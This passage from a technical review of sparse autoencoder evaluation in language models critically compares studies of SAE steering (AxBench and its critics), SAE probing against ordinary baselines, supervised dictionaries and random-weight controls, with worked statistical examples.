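Choosing a latent is also a selection, often from many more options than choosing settings. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of which is related to the property of interest. On 200 test examples, half with the property, each latent's accuracy would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the latents were independent, the best would reach about 0.64 by chance. Real latents are correlated and many rarely fire, so the figure would differ in practice. Picking the latent on one set of labelled examples and scoring it on another corrects for this, because a latent that scored well by luck would fall back to about 0.50 on the second set.

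## Choosing features and strengths for steering

Steering a model with an SAE requires choosing a latent and how strongly to activate it. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, SAEs performed far worse than simple baselines. Two later papers argued that the SAEs would have done much better with other latents.

### How AxBench scores a response

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", so each concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it. The supervised methods instead learn each concept from up to 144 example texts.

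The steered model answers ten instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

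The harmonic mean of ratings 2, 2 and 1 is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the ratings are 2, 2 and 0, the score is 0. An ordinary average would be 1.33, so a model that answers fluently but ignores the concept would still get credit.

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three ratings are 1. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at most 16.5% of their responses scored above zero. The benchmark mostly measures how often a method avoids failing completely on any of the three ratings.

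The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
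| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs scored lower on steering than prompting, fine-tuning and the difference of averages, but higher than the probe, which was one of the best detectors. Part of the probe's low steering score may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues chose its training settings by how well it detected concepts.

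Using labelled examples to choose the latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues concede that the low SAE scores partly reflect poor descriptions, which often name particular tokens and miss broader ideas. A latent with a wrong description may steer the model towards something real and still get a concept rating of 0.

### Selecting latents by what they do to the output

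Neuronpedia's descriptions summarise the texts on which a latent fires, but a latent's effect on the output may not match its description. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a latent that fires on the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most. Steering with that latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

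Their output score measures the effect directly. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output weights. Then they activate the latent strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens. The score is

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

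minus the same quantity without the intervention. It needs no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent.

On AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from removing latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
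| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The middle row shows that about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench at layer 31 appeared before any filtering. Within the rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge raised the unfiltered scores. But they also used another judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), sampled text at a lower temperature, and averaged each rating over the five responses before taking the harmonic mean. If one response is rated 2, 2 and 0 and another 0, 2 and 2, AxBench scores both as 0, while averaging first gives 1, 2 and 1, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. The prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores come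 from AxBench, which takes the harmonic mean first, so the claim that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is weak.

The filter also removes the concepts that belong to the rejected latents. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts that SAEs can steer towards, while the baselines' averages cover all 500. The filtered average can show that some latents steer well, but it doesn't help a user who needs a particular concept whose latent fails the filter.

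### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, published their reply in May 2026. They replaced the descriptions with tags such as "baseball", which users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange attach to their posts. For each latent they calculate the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and predict the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They score the match between latent and tag by

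2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

where TP counts correct predictions of the tag, FP false alarms and FN misses. With w = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score. They set w so that the score doesn't depend on how common a tag is, and their setting punishes false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. If a latent finds 60 of 100 tagged posts and wrongly picks 20 others, its ordinary F1 is 0.67, but its adjusted score is 0.33. Users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing, and the heavy penalty favours thresholds that pick out posts mainly about the topic.

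They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each of 11 forums. The SAEs have about 131,000 latents, so the pairs from each forum cover roughly one latent in 2,600.

With these latents, SAE steering on several forums came close to AxBench's LoRA scores, which are about 0.6 on Gemma-2-9B, but prompting still scored higher. The result also held for one layer and four forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had held out from tuning, which is good evidence that they had not overfit their settings. However, they could not steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with the public SAEs they tried.

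### What changed between the two studies

Much more than the labels differed from AxBench.

| Element | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen | Does an ablation isolate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Neuronpedia descriptions | Short user tags | Not from the concepts they name |
| Concepts and latents | Random sample | 50 best matches per forum | Partly |
| Output score | None | At least 0.001 | Yes, modest gain |
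| Sparsity | Higher L0 | L0 of about 10 | Yes, little effect |
| Strength search | 14 values, 10 instructions | 20 values, 20 instructions | No |
| Intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent's activation | No |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | No |
| Supervision | None for the standard SAE | Tagged posts, settings tuned on the judge's concept ratings | No |

The most useful ablation compares random latents with selected ones, using Neuronpedia descriptions for both. The selected latents steered better even without the output score, so selection helps independently of the new labels. But changing the latent also changes the concept, and some concepts are easier to work into an answer than others. For example, "baseball" fits into more conversations than "layout attributes in a UI design context", another of AxBench's concepts.

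Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept for which no latent matched well, and a result from AxBench suggests that this freedom matters. AxBench kept each concept fixed and used labelled examples to pick the best latent for it, but steering did not improve. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two procedures also used different texts and matching scores. A direct test would fix a list of tags in advance and report the score for all of them, including those without a good latent.

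Strength is a less likely explanation than it first appears, although choosing it separately for each latent can matter a lot. If one latent scores 1.2 at a strength of 100 and 0 at 400, and another does the reverse, using either strength for both gives an average of 0.6, while choosing separately gives 1.2. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one value for all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength independently for every concept and method. The differences are the scale of the strengths, the finer search and the larger number of instructions, which makes the choice less noisy.

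Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results largely consistent with AxBench. This suggests that the new search, layers and type of intervention had little combined effect, though some of these changes could have cancelled each other out. Fixing the activation probably did not help, because in AxBench's ablation it scored lower on average than adding the direction (0.088 against 0.165).

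### Did the baselines get the same effort?

Prompting also improved clearly with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that the model understands simple labels better. They argue that simple labels helping the judge is not the full explanation, because the gap between steering and prompting in concept ratings mostly closed. This is reasonable evidence that the new labels describe the latents' effects better, but the highest possible rating is 2, so the gap could also have shrunk because prompting had little room left to improve.

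Jørgensen and Hansen reran only the prompting baseline on the new concepts. They took the scores for LoRA and the other trained methods from AxBench, where the concepts came from a random sample of descriptions. The "close to LoRA" result therefore comes from comparing SAEs on concepts chosen to suit them with LoRA on randomly sampled ones. LoRA might also improve with short tags and hand-picked concepts. Training LoRA and a difference of averages on the same tagged posts would show whether SAEs have caught up.

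The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same concepts and instructions. The SAEs still had more tuning, with 20 strengths per latent but only one written prompt per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting has no parameters to select, but a researcher could write 20 prompts and choose among them using held-out instructions. Prompting won with less tuning, so the difference in tuning can't explain its win.

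One objection is that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained the model to follow instructions. The objection matters for judging whether an SAE has found real features, but for someone who only wants to control the output, this training is a reason to use prompts.

### Interpretability scores as a guide to steering

Many researchers choose latents that are easy to describe, assuming that these will also steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on whole SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they compared the average autointerpretability score of 100 latents with the SAE's steering score under AxBench's method.

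Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores order the same way minus the share they order differently. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this weak link may come partly from the labels, because the steering judge looked for the same descriptions that the autointerpretability score tests. A vague description could lower both scores.

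Wang and colleagues also propose selecting latents by how much activating each one raises or lowers the probability of the model's most likely next token.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the improvements calculated from these averages are 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tuned their own method more. For each SAE, they formed several subsets of latents, some as small as one latent, and kept the subset that steered best. They fixed the output score's subset at the same size. Part of the gain may therefore be luck, and scoring the chosen subset on new concepts would remove that part.

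After selection, the link with interpretability disappeared (tau was −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the latents that steer best. But this tau measures the link between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final score. SAEs that start low have more room for a large percentage gain, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher. The final scores could still be linked to interpretability.

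### The disagreement over L0

Wang and colleagues found the strongest link between interpretability and steering at an L0 of about 50, where tau was 0.54. Tau fell to 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Jørgensen and Hansen considered this a possible explanation for AxBench's low scores, since its SAEs had a high L0. In their ablation, however, SAEs with low and high L0 differed little in steering, which they contrast with Wang and colleagues' finding.

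The two results are compatible because a low L0 could make interpretability a better predictor of steering without making the SAEs steer better. Each tau value rests on only 15 SAEs from three models, and only the value at an L0 of 50 differs clearly from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen tested a single SAE design on one model, with an L0 of about 10, well below the range that Wang and colleagues covered. Neither study shows which L0 is best for steering in general.

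### Comparing methods at the same edit size

AxBench compares methods at their best strengths. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, instead compare them across a range of strengths. The strength α means something different in each method, so they measure how far the intervention moves the activation vector, relative to its length:

edit size = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

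If x has length 10 and the edit moves it by 3, the edit size is 0.3. Replacing x with its SAE reconstruction gives a positive edit size before any steering, because the reconstruction contains an error. Adding only the latent's direction to x, as in AxBench, avoids this error.

Bhalla and colleagues tested ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, on four models and counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. The logit lens and the tuned lens were the most successful methods overall. Both translate activations into scores for vocabulary tokens, and the researchers reversed this translation to steer towards a chosen word. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to achieve reasonable success, even though every probe had detected its topic with 100% accuracy.

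This ranking depends heavily on the task. A method with a direction for every token, such as the logit lens, suits a test that looks for one word, but Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens at all when the goal was to make the model answer in French. SAEs were also at a disadvantage because of their labels. One latent labeled "references to coffee" sometimes responded to beans, so activating it only sometimes produced the word "coffee".

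Bhalla and colleagues also plotted coherence against success rate, which removes the need to match strengths. Prompting gave a better combination of the two than any interpretability method. This agrees with AxBench, which used different tasks, a different success measure and a different judge, so prompting's lead is the best-supported result in this dispute.

### Doubts about the judge

Jørgensen and Hansen show four responses where they think AxBench's judge missed the concept. In one, a model steered with a latent labelled "cavalry" wrote about a horse that was ready to eat, and the judge rated the concept 0. A strict reader might agree with the judge, since a horse is not cavalry. The other three also got a 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so a higher concept rating would have left the overall score at 0.

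The judge made a clearer error on one of their ordinary examples. Steering with a latent labelled with a misspelling of "ornithology" produced text that described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches. The judge again rated the concept 0, although its other two ratings were 1. A concept rating of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1.

They also ran a small trial with Danish students, who rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but the ratings gave no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method. Bhalla and colleagues found that their own judge's coherence ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model), but this check did not cover ratings of whether a concept was present.

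Strict concept ratings may still lower scores for SAEs more than for prompting. A prompt contains the concept's label, so the model can simply repeat it, while steering with a latent often produces related words. Human ratings of prompted and steered responses to the same instructions would show how much of prompting's lead comes from strict rating.

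## Simple baselines and random controls

In the steering experiments, a written prompt did better than an SAE. Comparing SAE designs only with each other cannot reveal this, because it shows which SAE is best but not whether any of them is worth using. To find that out, researchers need to compare them with a carefully set up baseline. To find out how much of a score comes from what the SAE has learned, they need a random control, which is a version of the method, or of the model under study, in which random numbers replace some of the learned parts.

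An SAE can do well against a random control and badly against a probe, or the reverse. Suppose an SAE detects sarcasm with 0.80 accuracy, a random control gets 0.55 and a probe gets 0.90. The SAE has learned something about sarcasm, but the probe is the better detector. If the control gets 0.79 instead, the SAE's 0.80 is hardly evidence that training found a feature for sarcasm, whatever the probe scores.

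### What SAEs add to a set of probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, which are the source of the tasks in sae-probes. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether a named athlete plays basketball. In the main experiments, every probe used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of the text.

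They built the SAE probes as in sparse probing, applying logistic regression to the k most relevant latents (k = 16 or 128). The five baselines used the model's activations directly: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each baseline had ten settings to choose from.

An ordinary probe has to find one direction among thousands of dimensions, and with few or faulty examples it may settle on a wrong one. If latents match concepts, an SAE probe has far fewer plausible candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, and they tested four:

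- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples
- class imbalance, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- covariate shift, where the test texts differ from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language.

Kantamneni and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They compared methods using a design they call the quiver of arrows, where the quiver is the set of methods available to a practitioner. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and applies it to the test data. They did this once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC is what the SAE probes contribute.

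This contribution can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner who chooses between them by validation AUC picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUC of 0.88, when the baseline alone would have given 0.89. A researcher who reported the best test score from each set of methods would never see such a loss.

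With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, without a meaningful average gain at any level of difficulty. Selecting probes on validation data does not work under label noise or covariate shift, because the validation data is misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE probe did no better under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift. A Google DeepMind team got a similar result for probes that detect harmful intent, and Karvonen and colleagues report that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

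One latent shows why an SAE probe can fail under covariate shift. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

### Was the probing comparison fair?

Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to use partly by their average test AUC, which gave the SAEs a small advantage. But they ran the experiments on layer 20, where the baselines did best.

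One objection is that using the same layer for every task favours ordinary probes. The model might represent a concept with a few clear features at layer 12 but only in a scattered form at layer 20. An ordinary probe can combine many weak signals at layer 20, but an SAE probe with 16 latents cannot. A fairer comparison would include every method at several layers. The researchers replied that they would be surprised if this made a big difference, but they agreed that it could and that the choice somewhat favours probes. The objection is weaker for SAE probes with 128 latents, which can also combine many signals.

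A second objection is that the test is weak evidence about whether these SAEs can find properties nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Logistic regression can often find a direction for a labelled property without knowing any other feature. The result is still good evidence against using these SAEs to detect a property that someone has already labelled.

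### How a stronger baseline removed a gain

An earlier Anthropic experiment found SAE probes slightly ahead of ordinary ones on one dataset. The SAE probes used each latent's highest activation across all tokens of a text, instead of its activation on the last token. The ordinary probes likewise used the highest value of each entry of the activation vector. This method suits latents much better, because a latent's peak can mean that a concept appeared somewhere in the text, while the peak of a single entry usually has no clear meaning.

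Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the gain and then built a better baseline, which learns two vectors. It uses one to weight each token and the other to predict the property from the weighted tokens.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, highest activation | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or learned weighting of tokens | 8.7% |

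In the last row, the version of each method is chosen using validation data. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets (the paper gives the number of datasets as 60), so the better baseline removed about five wins. That is a small number, but it shows that most of the apparent gain came from looking at more tokens rather than from the SAE.

SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fires mostly on punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

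In a grammar dataset, another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labeled "grammatical". Logistic regression could also find such sentences, but here the SAE kept some advantage. On examples where a majority vote of three language models overruled the label, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was clearly more accurate than logistic regression.

These cases are harder to judge than the AUC scores. Someone who already knows that the final punctuation mark is the problem can find it with a simple probe, but the researchers discovered it by using the SAE. A fair test of discovery would give two groups, one with SAEs and one without, the same datasets and the same amount of time, and count the faults each finds.

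### Supervised dictionaries as an upper reference

When an SAE scores 0.60 on a test, a baseline or control cannot always show whether the SAE is poor or the test is hard. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) build a dictionary from labels to show what score is attainable. DAS has a similar role in MIB.

They use the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt has three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. For every value of an attribute, the supervised dictionary has one vector:

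u(value) = average activation over prompts with that value − average activation over all prompts

Adding the three vectors for a prompt to the overall average approximates the prompt's activation. The researcher can also use the vectors to edit activations simply, for example by subtracting u(John) and adding u(Mary) to change the single name from John to Mary. If one entry of the activation averages 1.0 over all prompts, 0.7 when the name is John and 1.6 when it is Mary, then u(John) is −0.3, u(Mary) is 0.6, and the edit raises the entry by 0.9.

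An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it would with the real activation from a prompt containing the new name. For an SAE, a search picks one latent to remove and one to add, which matches the two vectors in a supervised edit. The search does not require a latent that stands for "John", since an SAE might represent names in some other useful way.

This freedom means an edit can succeed even when the SAE has not separated the attributes. For example, an SAE could have one latent for every combination of two names and an order, and swapping a single latent would then replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes, and compare this with the supervised edit.

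When trained on activations from the Mary-and-John prompts, standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but Gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, as developers normally train them, did even worse than the standard SAEs trained on the prompts. The Gated and TopK results therefore show that some SAE designs can separate known attributes when the training data contains little else.

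A supervised dictionary can be no better than its attributes, which here came from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand. Few tasks have been studied that thoroughly. Makelov and colleagues also had to confirm that their dictionary could reconstruct and edit the activations before using it as a reference. Otherwise, an SAE could appear close to the upper reference only because the reference was poor.

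### Random models, from saliency maps to SAEs

Random controls were used earlier to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image classifier's decision is supposed to depend on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the classifier learned should change, but some methods produced almost the same map. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the classifier and measures how far its accuracy falls. Several popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

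In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the first of these tests to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights they replaced. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions with fuzzing.

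The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for the smallest ones. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also often close. In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Descriptions of the latents from this control scored near chance, so the scoring procedure does not give high scores to everything.

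This last control suggests an explanation. A model with random weights scrambles the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on one particular word, and a description that names the word will predict the latent well. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is equal on eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if latents come to represent more abstract properties. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in this way.

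Entropy cannot replace the autointerpretability score because the control with new random vectors also had consistently high entropy. A latent with high entropy fires on many tokens, so it may represent an abstract concept or nothing coherent. A high score together with high entropy is better evidence than either alone.

A high average score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned. Even the SAEs on random models may be accurate, since a random network does respond differently to different words. Heap and colleagues do not claim, however, that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

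Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-1B with SAEBench and found that SAEs on the trained model generally scored much higher than those on a random model, except on TPP. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the metrics. Several of SAEBench's tests require information about sentiment, professions or facts, which a random model hasn't learned, so even an SAE that describes that model perfectly can score badly on them. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are for comparing SAEs on the same model. On TPP, for example, the probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy.

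The SAEBench result therefore shows that the suite can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but not that it can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one on the same model. Testing that requires a control that randomizes parts of the SAE instead of the model.

### True features in artificial activations

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tests whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the true features. Its artificial activations have 100 dimensions and mix 3,200 known feature directions, of which about 20 are active at a time. The SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

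When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 features. TopK's result shows that the features could be recovered from this data, so the data does not explain BatchTopK's failure. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

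The 7% to 9% figure makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is. Feature frequencies in this version are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, so an SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all feature activity. Missing the rest is still a serious problem for safety work, where the property of interest may be rare.

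The low recovery may also depend on how the SAEs were trained. The paper repeats the test on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest average similarity to the true features (0.31 at k = 20, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.64 for TopK). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the reverse on the same data, but with different training settings and a slightly different measure of recovery. The experiment is strong evidence that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most features, but weaker evidence that these three designs will always do so.

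### SAEs with random parts

The second half of the paper compares ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three controls. All of them train on the same 500 million tokens.

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights decide what each latent responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
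- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.

According to the paper, these controls match fully trained SAEs in autointerpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These pairs come from more than one control. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the other two to the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, look less even:

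| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control comes close to the trained SAE in every column. Taking the best control for each metric is reasonable for testing whether that metric alone can prove that an SAE has learned features, but it would be misleading as evidence that an SAE with random parts can pass the whole set of tests.

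The frozen decoder is also a weak control for probing, because its encoder was trained without constraints and probing scores hardly depend on the latents' directions, as Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder showed. The frozen encoder, which scored 0.638, is the relevant control for testing whether training the encoder improves probing scores.

Even so, 0.638 is surprisingly high. Guessing gives 0.50, so an SAE with random encoder weights got 62% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents also had autointerpretability scores above 0.7 in a test where guessing gives 0.50.

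### How random is a direction held near its start?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the closest matches, and much of the paper's argument therefore depends on how little this decoder can learn. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The paper calculates that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. It concludes that the latents cannot align with features and that the control's good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

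The calculation is right for close alignment, but it does not rule out partial alignment. Suppose a latent starts in the random direction r, and a feature f is perpendicular to it. The latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine similarity with r is exactly 0.8, so the rule permits it. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6, about 29 times the typical value for a random direction. Every latent can be this similar to any one feature. When several latents are active, their random parts partly average out because they point in unrelated directions, while their learned parts can add up.

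A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a latent turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, compared with 90 degrees for a perpendicular direction. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore better described as an SAE with restricted learning than as a random one. The paper's results with stricter limits fit this description. In the table below, the third column gives the largest cosine similarity that a latent can reach with a direction perpendicular to its start. The frozen decoder explains less variance here than in the previous table because all the SAEs here started from uniformly random directions. In the previous table, its directions came from a distribution fitted to the model's activations.

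| Minimum cosine with start | Largest turn | Reach towards a new direction | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | any | 1 | 0.852 | 0.720 |

Letting directions turn by up to 18 degrees gives most of the improvement over frozen directions. The paper presents this as support for its "lazy training" hypothesis, that SAEs reach good scores through tiny adjustments to random directions. But a reach of 0.31 is 15 times the typical random similarity, so these adjustments may contain much of what the SAE has learned about the model. Measuring how closely the soft-frozen latents match those of a fully trained SAE would help decide between the two interpretations.

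### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

Whether controls "match" trained SAEs also depends on how much the scores vary. Chanin's minimum reliable differences, measured on another SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, give a rough standard.

| Score | Trained minus control | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Autointerpretability | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.029 | 0.035 |
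| Probing, five latents | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | −0.008 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the trained SAE is better on autointerpretability, though that comparison rests on a single run with a somewhat different procedure. For probing with one latent, the gap is too small to interpret. With five latents, the score is steadier and the gap is more than four times the threshold, so whether the control appears to match the trained SAE depends on k, the number of latents used.

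On RAVEL, the control leads by 0.008, which exceeds the scoring noise but is too small to be meaningful given the variation between seeds. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.049 for the trained SAE and 0.038 for the control.

The paper reports significance tests with three seeds for each SAE, covering two designs, five versions of the controls and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The exceptions are concentrated in the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse than the trained SAE in only 2 of 6 comparisons on probing and none of 6 on RAVEL. Against the controls with a fully frozen part, the trained SAE was significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence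 that two SAEs are equally good.

Some of the RAVEL comparisons were very unlikely to show a difference between trained SAEs and controls. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves the intended fact unaltered but also preserves all the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and most controls 0.49. The trained SAEs barely edit anything there, so a control's similar score shows little about how good the control is. At layer 12, by contrast, the trained SAE scored 0.720, while the frozen decoder's 0.554 was much closer to the score expected from no edit.

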